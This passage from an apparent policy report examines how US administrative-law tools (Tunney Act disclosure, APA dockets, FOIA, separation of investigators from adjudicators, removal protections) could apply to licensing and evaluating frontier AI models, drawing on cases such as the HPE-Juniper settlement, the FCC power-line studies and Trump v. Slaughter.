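Pitts nevertheless approved the settlement on August 12, 2026. An earlier appeals court decision had allowed a settlement to stand after a missed deadline, partly because nobody had shown that the delay caused harm. Pitts thought hiding contacts was more serious than a delay, but he concluded that the public had ultimately not been harmed because the states had since exposed the contacts.

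This reasoning gives companies a weak incentive to be honest. A company faces no penalty if nobody discovers an omission, and if somebody does, the discovery itself can repair the harm and save the settlement. By uncovering contacts that HPE should have disclosed, the states weakened their own case for rejecting the deal. Pitts could hardly have treated the contacts as still secret, but his order imposed no penalty for the violation.

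The judge approved the terms mainly because, if he rejected them, the government might lose at trial or drop its case, and HPE would then keep Juniper with no conditions. He thought the merger might well reduce competition and that the conditions would help only to a limited extent. He also held that he could not reject a settlement solely because of how the parties had reached it.

Lawyers on each side described the ruling in ways that favored their side. Gibson Dunn (2026), which led HPE's defense, emphasized that the court had rejected all of the states' substantive objections. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the court had approved the deal "under duress" after the administration threatened to drop the lawsuit. Pitts's order describes a reasonable chance that the government would drop the suit, which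 is less than a threat. Legal experts quoted in the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) asked whether the Act still had any practical effect.

That may go too far. Without the Act, the states would have had no proceeding to join, and the public would probably know much less about how HPE got its settlement. The states can also still use what they learned to bring their own lawsuit challenging the merger. But the disclosure came more from subpoenas and sworn testimony than from the company's filing, and few outsiders have the money and legal standing to do what the states did.

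The Act also has a gap, because a company has to describe its contacts only when it asks a court to approve a settlement. If the same lobbying had persuaded the Justice Department to drop the case, HPE would have got a better result and would not have had to disclose anything under section 16(g).

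## Open dockets and decisions confined to the record

Disclosure rules let outsiders see who contacted officials and sometimes what they said. Open dockets constrain the decision, because the agency has to publish its evidence and a court then judges the decision on that evidence. A private call can still change an official's mind, but the agency's lawyers cannot defend the decision by citing something only the official heard.

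### How a docket constrains a decision

If the Commerce Department wanted to bar developers from releasing any model able to break into a hospital's network without human help, section 553 of the APA would normally require it to publish the proposed rule, take written comments, and issue the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. Courts have interpreted these steps to also require a response to significant comments, according to Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*. The D.C. Circuit would also expect the department to disclose the technical studies behind the rule early enough for people to criticize them.

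Comments do seem to affect rules. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies and used language models to match them with the final rules. When a comment was compared with a related provision that the agency had added to the final rule, the new text used the commenter's wording in 26 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for provisions the agency had modified. These rates leave out comments that matched no change, and an agency may sometimes have chosen the same words independently.

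If someone challenges an agency's decision in court, the court can uphold it only for the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on stock they bought during its reorganization, saying that earlier court decisions required this. The Court disagreed and refused to uphold the order on grounds the Commission had not relied on. An agency can still try again after such a loss. The Commission reached the same result with a better explanation, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947.

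*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) set a similar limit on evidence. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a park in Memphis without explaining why. Lower courts relied on statements that officials wrote for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court said those statements were not enough, and that judges should review the material the Secretary had when he decided. The D.C. Circuit later said that a court should have "neither more nor less information than did the agency".

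Under either case, a court does not usually ask whether the published reason was the real one.

### The Clean Air Act docket

The APA does not mention a docket. Congress wrote a much stricter system into the Clean Air Act in 1977, and it covers most of the major air pollution rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues. The U.S. Code's *Administrative proceedings and judicial review* sets out what the EPA must file and when:

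| Deadline | What the EPA must put in the docket |
|---|---|
| When it publishes the proposal | All data, information and documents on which the proposal relies; drafts sent to the White House budget office for review by other agencies, with those agencies' written comments and the EPA's replies |
| Promptly on receipt | Written comments and documents from the public; transcripts of hearings |
| As soon as possible after they become available | Later documents that the EPA considers of "central relevance" |
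| When it issues the final rule | Later drafts and written comments from the same White House review |

The proposal must summarize the data, the methods used to obtain and analyze them, and the main legal and policy considerations. The EPA must accept spoken as well as written comments, and keep the record open for 30 days after a hearing so that people can rebut what was said there. When it issues the final rule, it must explain any major changes from the proposal and answer every significant comment. Most importantly, it may not base the rule, even in part, on information that is not in the docket on the day it issues the rule.

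The D.C. Circuit enforced that last deadline strictly in a dispute over ozone limits. The EPA had added documents after its head signed the rule but before it appeared in the *Federal Register*. The Environmental Law Reporter's *American Petroleum Inst. v. Costle* (1979) records that the court removed them at the industry challengers' request.

The system has gaps. The public can read the White House review drafts, but the statute excludes them from the record that judges use. The EPA decides which later documents are centrally relevant. The statute's text covers only documents. In *Sierra Club v. Costle*, the D.C. Circuit extended it to important conversations but made an exception for one with President Carter. A court can strike down a rule for a procedural error only if the rule would probably have been significantly different without the error.

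Lobbying before a public proposal is also hard to see. The companies edited the White House's withheld review framework before any public proposal, so a similar law for AI would have covered their edits only if officials relied on information in them.

### The redacted radio studies

In October 2004 the FCC adopted rules for sending broadband internet over electric power lines. The lines leak radio signals, and amateur radio operators feared interference. The FCC concluded that the risk was low, based partly on "our own field testing". The D.C. Circuit's *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008) describes how the operators' association, the ARRL, tried to see those tests.

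Before the rule came out, the ARRL made a FOIA request and got one document. It asked again afterwards. In December 2004, too late for anyone to comment, the FCC released five staff studies with parts blacked out. The FCC said it had relied on the studies but not on the blacked-out passages, which it described as preliminary results and staff opinions.

The judges read the redacted passages in private and found summaries of test data, recommendations and conclusions about the methods. The FCC had left some headings visible, including "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL" (high-frequency broadband over power lines). The court held that the FCC could not rely on a study while hiding the parts that might count against its decision. It ordered the FCC to release the full studies and take comments on them, but did not cancel the rule.

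The court also wanted a better explanation of how quickly the signals fade. Inspectors can measure a signal near a power line and calculate its strength farther away. The FCC assumed a drop of 40 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance, while the ARRL submitted British studies suggesting 20. If a reading at 3 meters is 30 decibels above the limit that applies at 30 meters, the system passes by 10 decibels under the FCC's assumption and fails by 10 under the ARRL's figure.

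According to ARRL (2009), the FCC did nothing about the studies for almost a year after the ruling and released them only after another FOIA request. One redacted passage, from a test in Allentown, Pennsylvania, described emissions with "no noticeable decay" 230 meters along the line. In another study, the FCC had left in an executive's argument that his system would have passed if inspectors had measured the distance differently, but had blacked out the staff's comment that the argument was "invalid". The ARRL picked these examples, but the Allentown passage is plainly a measurement and not an opinion.

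In 2011 the FCC kept the 40-decibel figure but explained it more fully and somewhat strengthened protection against interference. As in *Chenery*, the court could require the agency to explain its decision but not to reach a different one.

The ARRL succeeded partly because the FCC had cited the tests in its own order. Judge David Tatel, who agreed with the ruling, noted that agencies may exclude a study from the record "simply by declining to rely on" it. If an agency had run the same tests, disliked the results and never mentioned them, the omission would have been much harder to detect.

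The legal basis for the ruling is also uncertain. Judge Brett Kavanaugh accepted the ruling as precedent, but wrote that the duty to disclose studies "cannot be squared with the text" of section 553. He also thought it conflicted with *Vermont Yankee*, in which the Supreme Court stopped judges from adding their own procedures to rulemaking. Kavanaugh now sits on the Supreme Court, which could end the duty in a suitable case. The Clean Air Act docket is less vulnerable to this objection because Congress wrote its requirements into the statute.

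### Secrets in a public file

An agency can keep information confidential and still let critics test it. The usual method is to file a redacted version of a document for the public and a full version for the few people allowed to read it under a protective order, which also limits how they may use it.

In merger reviews, the FCC has typically limited the most sensitive papers to outside lawyers and consultants who play no part in their clients' business decisions. They sign a promise to use the papers only in that proceeding. A competitor's lawyer can challenge the merging companies' figures in a confidential filing, but cannot tell the competitor's executives what the figures are.

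Agencies have to justify even this limited access. In *CBS Corp. v. FCC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit threw out an order that would have let outside lawyers and experts read television companies' contracts with cable and satellite operators, because the FCC had not adequately explained why they needed to see the contracts. In frontier AI, many of the people best able to check a safety test work for a competing developer or may soon join one, so the agency would have to look for reviewers in universities and independent testing organizations.

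People outside a proceeding have to rely on FOIA, whose exemption for confidential business information became easier to claim after *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each store received in food stamp payments. Lower courts had generally let agencies withhold such information only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is required. Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, agencies must still foresee some harm from releasing information before they can withhold it, though courts have disagreed about what this requirement adds.

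A developer's internal test results would probably be exempt from disclosure, especially if the government had promised confidentiality. Results from the government's own tests are harder to withhold under the same exemption, because it covers only information that the government obtained from someone else. An agency that wants to be able to publish a score should run the test itself or agree on publication with the developer beforehand.

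Congress can also decide that some business information must be public. Under the Clean Air Act, companies can ask the EPA to protect trade secrets in the records it demands from them, "except for emission data". A law on frontier models could treat safety test results the same way, letting developers keep their training methods confidential but not those results.

### The file for a model evaluation

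No law now says how to divide a model evaluation between public and confidential files. The table shows one reasonable division.

| Part of the evaluation | Public | Under a protective order | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Overall results, number of attempts, passing threshold | Results for each task | Results that reveal classified information |
| Methods | Type of task, tools allowed, time and computing power | Exact questions, prompts and grading code | Classified tests |
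| Exploit details | Type of flaw, severity and success rate; more after a fix | Enough for the developer and approved experts to reproduce it | Working attacks that nobody needs to see to check the result |
| Weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | A digital fingerprint of the tested version | Supervised testing without a copy | The weights themselves |

The public file should include the number of attempts because readers need it to judge how precise a score is. If a jailbreak works in 14 of 20 attempts, the measured success rate is 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 48 and 85 percent. A competitor who reported only "70 percent" would make the result sound more precise than it is.

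Exact test questions should stay confidential while the test is in use, or developers could train a model to answer them. But critics need to see some of the questions and answers under a protective order, because a grading program can mark a harmless answer as dangerous or miss a dangerous one.

The weights are the easiest part to classify because anyone who copies them has the model, and outsiders can check most results without them by testing the model through an interface that the developer or the government controls. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files, would let an inspector confirm that the developer released the version that officials tested. The fingerprint should also cover the filters and instructions around the model, since changing those can weaken the safeguards even if the weights stay the same.

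The radio case also suggests that a redaction should depend on the harm the information could cause. A caveat such as "the grader may have missed some attacks" is rarely dangerous to publish. Someone other than the officials defending the decision should check the redactions, as the judges did in that case.

### Evidence that never reaches the file

Agencies compile their own records, and courts presume that they do so properly. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that privileged internal deliberations are not part of the record and that an agency does not have to list them. A challenger who suspects that something else is missing usually cannot question officials or demand their emails. When an agency has explained its decision, *Overton Park* requires the challenger to first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior.

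This is difficult because the proof is often in the missing material. Courts sometimes help. Tatel cited a 1975 case in which the court allowed limited discovery to find out whether an agency had withheld documents, and a 1992 case in which the court made the EPA add to the record internal papers showing its own experts' views.

The best-known exception concerned the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he had added a citizenship question because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. After states and advocacy groups sued, the government added more than 12,000 pages to its original record. The new pages showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court called the official reason contrived and sent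 the decision back. The Court thought the trial judge had ordered discovery too early, but it considered the evidence anyway.

Discovery cannot recover messages that no longer exist. In March 2025, senior officials discussed planned air strikes in Yemen in a group on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. *The Atlantic* reported that the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had set some messages to disappear after one week and others after four. The watchdog group American Oversight sued to preserve the messages. The CIA told the court that a later screenshot from its director's account showed the group's name and some changes to the group's settings, but no substantive messages.

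Federal law requires officials who do government business on a private account to copy the messages to an official account within 20 days, but private groups have little power to enforce this. In June 2025 the judge in the Signal case ordered steps to save messages still at risk, but concluded that he could probably do nothing about those already lost.

The same problem could affect decisions about frontier models. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covers emails, text messages, and "messages on messaging applications." There is no public evidence that officials used disappearing messages to discuss Fable 5. But if a company executive had sent one on June 11 with a one-week timer, it would have been deleted about seven weeks before Protect Democracy made its request.

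### Rules issued without notice

A docket is much less useful if the agency opens it after the rule takes effect. Section 553 lets agencies skip notice and comment for "good cause", when those steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies that do so often issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before they ask for comments.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) gives a baseline for the years before the current administration. From January 2013 to January 2025, agencies issued 1,177 major rules, mainly those with large economic effects. Of these, 128 (about 11 percent) were interim or direct final rules issued without a prior proposal. The pandemic accounted for 55 of the 128.

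The practice seems to have spread since then. *Access Denied* (Minovi 2025) looked at roughly 600 final rules from six science agencies and found that the agencies had skipped notice and comment for 182 of them, about 30 percent, in the administration's first six months. The report is from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes many of the administration's policies. The 30 percent figure includes minor rules, so it is not directly comparable with GAO's.

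The evidence of a change in policy is better. *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) reports that in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to repeal certain rules without public comment if they conflicted with recent Supreme Court decisions. The health department had already dropped its 1971 policy of inviting comments on grants and benefits when the APA did not require it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* describes an October White House memo that again encouraged agencies to use the good cause exception for rules they considered "facially unlawful".

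Courts have resisted some attempts to skip public comment. In February 2026 the Justice Department changed the procedure for immigration appeals without asking for comments first, partly on the ground that the rule involved foreign affairs. Hart-Curran and Kranz report that a federal judge in Washington rejected this argument because it would have exempted nearly every immigration rule, and threw out much of the rule. The government has appealed. The outcome could affect a rule on frontier models, since the government could argue that almost any restriction on advanced AI affects relations with China. That argument would be stronger for a rule about foreign users than for one about domestic safety testing.

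Coghlan (2025) explains in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* that courts are less likely to cancel a rule issued without prior comment if the agency takes comments afterwards and then issues a new final version. But one study that Hart-Curran and Kranz cite found that agencies had never finalized about 60 percent of the interim rules published since the early 1990s, so many people who commented on them may never have received an answer.

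### Fake and machine-written comments

Comment systems can also fail by letting in too much. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and in 2021 the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

Fake comments came from both sides. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments in favor of repealing net neutrality rules, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* gives the example of a comment filed in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, seven years after he died. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments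 against repeal. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* notes that the Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies themselves had broken New York law.

Fake comments should matter less than these numbers suggest, because the APA does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive (Marcum and Paine 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot*). But large numbers attract press coverage, and until recently they were very easy to fake. The comment form on regulations.gov, the government's main comment website, included a question about how many people an attached file represented, and the site added the answer to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on a public lands docket, and the count jumped from 310 to more than a million by the next day. The government removed the question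 on September 4, 2026, but did not correct the old totals. A maintenance order for one type of aircraft still showed 656,575 comments received and four posted.

Evidence on AI-written comments is more mixed. In June 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region voted 7 to 5 to reject a plan to phase out gas appliances, Canary Media reported, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against the plan. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, found that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. It is unclear how much of the text AI wrote or whether the comments changed any votes.

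The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* found very few AI-written comments in two FCC proceedings. However, one proceeding had only 61 comments, and the AI detector the institute used may have missed some AI-written ones.

Spangher and colleagues tested how well language models comment on proposed rules. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched points that people had made, and the models' comments contained fewer specifics, citations and personal experiences than people's did. Better models will probably narrow this gap. In a docket on a frontier model, staff could easily group and set aside thousands of identical complaints. A few invented test reports with plausible numbers could do more harm, because staff would have to try to reproduce each one.

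The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, aims to help agencies manage mass and computer-generated comments without discouraging real campaigns. For technical claims about a model, it would help more to require commenters to give their names, disclose any financial interest in the outcome, and describe their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.

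## Separating investigators from judges inside an agency

A docket can show what outsiders told an agency, but decision-makers also listen to their own staff. An investigator who has spent months building a case against a company usually believes in it, and may talk every day with the official who will decide it. Section 554(d) of the APA separates investigators from decision-makers in formal adjudication, but one of its exceptions would cover most decisions about releasing a frontier model.

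### What section 554(d) forbids

Under the official text on GovInfo, the employee who presides over the hearing, usually an administrative law judge, may not consult "a person or party on a fact in issue" unless every party has notice and a chance to take part. The Supreme Court has read this ban to cover other officials at the judge's own agency. A judge who doubts the reported success rate of a jailbreak therefore cannot privately ask the agency's testing lab about it. She has to raise the question at the hearing, where the developer can hear the answer and dispute it. The judge also may not work under anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency, so the head of enforcement cannot supervise her.

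Under the National Archives text, another rule bars investigators and prosecutors from advising on the decision in their own case or "a factually related case", except openly, as witnesses or lawyers. The related-case wording could matter for AI, because the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. An engineer who investigated the jailbreak for a case against one developer could not privately advise on a case against another. But a staff scientist who had no part in either investigation could privately advise the agency's heads.

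The Supreme Court explained the purpose of these rules in *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950). Immigration officials wanted to deport a Chinese sailor who had overstayed his shore leave. An immigrant inspector presided over the hearing and also had to present the government's case, because it had sent no separate prosecutor. Inspectors did not normally hear cases they had investigated themselves, but they heard each other's, so an inspector who ruled against a colleague might later have that colleague judge one of his own investigations.

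The Supreme Court held that deportation hearings had to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, and said that one of the Act's fundamental purposes was to end the practice of combining the roles of prosecutor and judge. About seven months later, Congress exempted deportation hearings from those rules.

### The exception for first-time licenses

Section 554(d) does not apply to applications for initial licenses, to cases about the rates, facilities or practices of public utilities and carriers, or to agency heads. Most commissions could not function without the exception for agency heads, because the same commissioners approve investigations and rule on the resulting cases. But it exempts the people who make the final decision from a rule that binds the judge below them.

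The license exception reflects a view that licensing resembles rulemaking. Nobody is accused of wrongdoing, the questions are often technical, and the agency may need advice from everyone on its staff who understands them. This argument is serious when applied to frontier models, because few people in government can interpret a test of hacking capabilities. If the testers could not explain their results in private, the official deciding the case might have nobody else to ask.

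Suppose Congress passed a law that only barred developers from releasing a frontier model without a license from the Commerce Department. The law would not require a hearing on the record, so section 554 would not apply. If Congress added that requirement, the APA would ban private contact from outsiders and confine the decision to the hearing record, but it would still let the engineer who tested the model help write the decision. The table assumes that no other exemption applies, such as the one for decisions based solely on tests.

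| What the law requires | Ban on private contact from outsiders | Decision confined to the record | Investigators kept out of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A license before release | No | No | No |
| A license before release, after a hearing on the record | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, with separation of staff written into the law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hearing on the record before the agency withdraws a license | Yes | Yes | Yes |

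Even with a hearing, the developer might never get to question the engineer, because the U.S. Code lets an agency take all the evidence on an application for an initial license in writing if this does not prejudice a party.

A developer would have more protection against losing a license than against never getting one. That makes sense for a business such as a radio station, which may apply once and then operate for decades. But AI companies replace their models every few months, and each new model would probably need an initial license. Updates to a licensed model are a less clear case, since the agency might treat them as new applications or as changes to the existing license.

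Congress could fix this with one sentence that applies section 554(d) to these licenses. Otherwise, a developer who objects to the tester's role would have to rely on the Constitution.

### The constitutional minimum

The Constitution requires much less separation than the APA. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), Wisconsin's medical board investigated a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee and then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his license. A lower court stopped the hearing because the board would be judging charges from its own investigation.

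The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that combining the two jobs does not in itself violate due process and that courts should presume officials are honest and able to keep an open mind. A challenger must show that the risk of actual bias in the particular case is too high. The justices compared the board to a judge who issues an arrest warrant and later presides at the trial.

The Court has been stricter about a judge who earlier acted as prosecutor in the same case. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), it held that a state judge should not have taken part in a death penalty appeal because, as district attorney years earlier, he had approved seeking that penalty. An official who personally pressed for a ban on a model and then ruled on that ban might have a similar problem, but an office that tested the model and then decided whether to license it probably would not.

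### Access to the commissioners' advice at the SEC

On paper, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had the separation that section 554(d) requires. Its Division of Enforcement investigates and prosecutes companies and individuals. A separate group of lawyers, called Adjudication, writes confidential memos advising the commissioners how to rule. Enforcement argues its side in motions and briefs, as the accused party does.

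In its April 2022 *Commission Statement Relating to Certain Administrative Adjudications*, the SEC disclosed a failure in this system. The Secretary's office kept Enforcement and Adjudication memoranda in the same databases, and nobody had blocked Enforcement staff from opening Adjudication's. Enforcement's administrative staff, who were collecting their own division's memoranda for a central file, did not distinguish between the two kinds. As a result, they also emailed Adjudication memoranda to one another and uploaded many to a database that every Enforcement lawyer could open.

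The SEC (2023) published fuller findings 14 months later, after interviewing more than 250 current and former staff and analyzing over 25 million rows of access logs. Enforcement's administrative staff had opened advice specific to the case in 28 pending cases, and only general advice on procedural steps that affected many cases in 61 others. The agency had already disclosed two more cases, then in the federal courts, against the accountant Michelle Cochran and the fund manager George Jarkesy. Administrative staff had opened nine memoranda about Jarkesy's case.

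A few documents reached people with more influence. Staff in the New York office emailed several memoranda to a lawyer who supervised other Enforcement lawyers, to ask whether to file them. Thirteen weekly reports to senior Enforcement officials briefly described Adjudication's recommendations.

The SEC found no evidence that the prosecutors in the 28 cases had read the advice before the commissioners acted on it. Enforcement's filings support this finding. In 23 cases it filed nothing between the day someone first opened a memorandum and the day of the commissioners' vote, and its filings in the other five dealt with different subjects. But a prosecutor who read a memorandum after one vote could have learned what the commissioners' advisers thought of a case that was still open. In addition, the people who ran the review reported to the SEC's General Counsel, whose office includes the Adjudication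 lawyers.

The agency then gave up most of the affected cases that were still open. The SEC's *Order Dismissing Proceedings* (2023) lists 42 proceedings, including the one against Cochran, which had begun seven years earlier. Separate orders dealt with 47 requests to lift bans on working in the industry. The SEC said it was preserving its resources and took no view on whether the charges were true. NCLA (2023), the legal group that represented Cochran, said the agency appeared to be trying to avoid scrutiny. Both explanations could be right. Defending dozens of cases against claims of unfairness would have been expensive, partly because the defendants would have demanded to question SEC staff.

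Section 554(d) may not have prohibited what happened, because it stops prosecutors from giving advice on a decision, and the SEC's prosecutors could read advice that others had given. Reading that advice can be just as unfair. A prosecutor who learns that the commissioners' advisers doubt a witness can find a better one before the defendant knows there is a problem. Any rule for reviews of frontier models would need to cover reading as well as advising, and someone would have to check that the computer systems enforced it.

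### Undisclosed influence on patent judges

At the patent office, the pressure on judges came from their own managers. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board hears challenges to existing patents, normally in panels of three judges. A panel decides whether a challenge deserves a trial and, if so, whether the patent is valid. In 2017 managers began reviewing drafts of important decisions before the judges issued them, a practice called Management Review. The office did not publish its policy on these reviews until 2022.

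*Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (Wright, 2022) reports to Congress what GAO learned from the board's judges. In January 2022, GAO surveyed all 234 judges outside senior management, and 204 answered. Some questions went only to judges who had worked on challenges to existing patents.

| What judges reported | Share | Judges asked |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight affected their independence | 75% | 204 |
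| They felt pressure from Management Review to change part of a decision | 67% | 142 |
| They felt obliged to accept managers' substantive comments at least half the time | 63% | 142 |
| Managers had influenced the outcome of one of their own cases without telling the parties | 33% | 157 |
| A director of the patent office had done so | 20% | 157 |

The 75 percent figure combines 32 percent who reported only a small effect and 43 percent who reported a moderate or large one. Even if oversight had affected none of the judges who did not respond, the figure would have fallen only to 65 percent.

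The 33 percent figure is more worrying, because these judges were describing the outcomes of their own cases. But a judge could answer yes because of a single occasion, and the average respondent had been on the board for ten years, so the survey cannot show how many decisions managers changed. Some judges said that managers rarely interfered with rulings on whether a patent was valid, and were more likely to influence whether a trial took place.

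In a written answer, one judge said that managers had deleted about half of a dissenting opinion, and that the judge never learned who did it. Managers told GAO that, on rare occasions, they had removed judges who disagreed with a decision or would not follow the office's policy. They told the parties that the judge was unavailable. Officials said that fewer than 1 percent of panel changes were a form of oversight. However, of the 127 judges who had seen a panel changed or expanded in these cases, 20 percent thought the purpose was to influence the outcome or the reasoning.

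Section 554(d) does not address this problem, because the managers were not investigating or prosecuting anyone. They also had a legitimate reason to review drafts, since more than 200 judges would otherwise interpret the same law in different ways. The unfairness came mainly from secrecy. In the lead opinion in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court criticized such methods for giving the parties "neither an impartial decision by a panel of experts nor a transparent decision" by an accountable official.

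The patent office has since changed its rules. GAO's *Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2022), the final report, made four recommendations, and GAO now lists all four as carried out. A June 2024 rule keeps the director and other managers out of a panel's decision until the panel has issued it. Other judges may still comment on a draft, but the panel can ignore their comments without affecting anyone's performance review.

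### A director who decides openly but without reasons

The 2024 rule limits how the director can influence the judges but does not stop the director from taking a decision away from them. In October 2025 a new director, John Squires, took back the decision whether to hold a trial, which previous directors had delegated to the board. He wrote in the USPTO's *An Open Letter From America's Innovation Agency* (2025) that Congress had given this decision to the director, and the statute says so.

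Squires consults at least three judges but usually gives no reasons, according to the law firm Finnegan. His first notice rejected 13 challenges at once without explanation. The share of challenges that led to a trial fell from about 65 percent in October 2024 to about 37 percent in February 2026, as IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026) reports. Squires did not cause all of the decline, since refusals began to outnumber approvals in April 2025, soon after an acting director took over part of the decision. But he has approved only 25.9 percent of challenges, compared with annual rates of 58 to 68 percent from 2021 to 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *Squires Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty at PTAB* (2026).

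Companies that lose have almost no way to appeal, because the patent statute makes the director's choice final. Fish & Richardson's *Federal Circuit Denies All Mandamus Petitions Challenging Discretionary Denial Policies* reports that the appeals court for patent cases rejected every emergency request to overturn the new approach. In one of these rulings, described in Patently-O's *The Unreviewable Director* (2025), the judges held only that the company had no "clear and indisputable right" to the order it wanted, and stressed that they were not deciding whether the policy was lawful.

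The new system is better than secret editing in one respect, because everyone knows who made the decision. But a company that gets a one-line refusal can't tell whether the director misunderstood its evidence or heard something from a competitor. A law that let the Commerce Secretary personally grant or refuse model licenses without giving reasons would create the same problem.

### Presidential control of the people who decide

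The President has also gained much more control over officials who decide cases. Executive Order 14215 makes the legal interpretations of the President and the Attorney General binding on all executive branch employees, with no exception for those who act as judges. If a future statute banned models with "dangerous capabilities" and the Attorney General interpreted that phrase narrowly, an administrative law judge might have to accept the interpretation even if the developer's opponents had the better argument.

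The Supreme Court then made it easier for Presidents to fire the heads of independent agencies. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Court voted 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* to strike down that limit and overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld it.

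Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on the Constitution's grant of executive power to a single President. He reasoned that officials who use that power act for the President, so the President must be able to remove them. He relied heavily on the First Congress, which in 1789 created the first departments on the understanding that the President could fire their heads. He also treated the FTC's in-house hearings as a use of executive power, like its investigations and lawsuits. Acting partly as judges therefore no longer protects a commission's members from removal.

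The argument for this control is accountability. Voters can punish a President for a bad decision, but they cannot vote out a commissioner whom nobody can fire. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that having several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The patent board is an example, because three judges signed decisions that somebody else had partly written. By the same argument, the public should know whom to blame if a licensed AI model helps someone attack a power grid.

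In an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Slaughter argued that commissioners need independence to decide cases on their merits. A person whose case is before an agency has a stronger claim to an independent decision-maker than someone who dislikes a new rule. Voters will rarely notice an unfair ruling against one company, and those who do may approve of it if the company is unpopular. Elections are also poorly suited to settling technical questions, such as whether a jailbreak works.

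In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the older precedent that Roberts relied on, Chief Justice William Howard Taft recognized part of this concern. He accepted that some officials have judicial duties that a President cannot properly influence in a particular case. But he added that the President could still fire the official afterwards because of the decision. That rule protects the case at hand better than later ones, because the official's successor will know why the job became vacant.

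The accountability argument seems stronger for policy questions than for factual ones. How much risk the country should accept from AI is a political choice, so it makes sense for an elected President to control it, but whether a particular model can break into a hospital's network is a question of fact. An agency could let political appointees set the risk threshold and have protected experts decide whether a model has crossed it, although *Slaughter* makes it uncertain how much protection those experts could have.

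The decision does not affect the rules on private contact or separation of staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural statutes such as the APA. Congress could also require a supermajority vote, so that a commission could not act without support from a member of the minority party. The rule would do little good if the President fired the minority members and did not replace them. It could also delay a decision about a dangerous model.

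*Slaughter* changes very little for the existing reviews of frontier models, because the President could already fire the Commerce Secretary and the head of BIS. It matters more for proposals to create an independent AI commission. Congress can still give such a commission expert members and fixed terms, but it probably cannot stop the President from removing the members if they write binding rules, bring lawsuits or decide cases. The Court left open whether Congress may protect members of specialized courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from removal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the three dissenting justices asked why such courts would be exempt, given the majority's view of adjudication. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors, but it relied on the Fed's distinct history, which an AI commission would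 not share.

### Job protection for administrative law judges

Federal law lets an agency remove an administrative law judge only for good cause, after a hearing before the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate body. Without this protection, an agency could fire a judge for ruling against its prosecutors, and the separation in section 554(d) would have little effect.

Administrative law judges' protection from removal was already in doubt before *Slaughter*. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a double layer of protection at an accounting regulator, whose members could be removed only for cause, by SEC commissioners who had similar protection. The Court left open whether the same reasoning applied to administrative law judges. In 2022 a federal appeals court held in Jarkesy's case that it did apply to the SEC's judges, but other courts upheld the protection at other agencies. In February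 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer defend the judges' protection.

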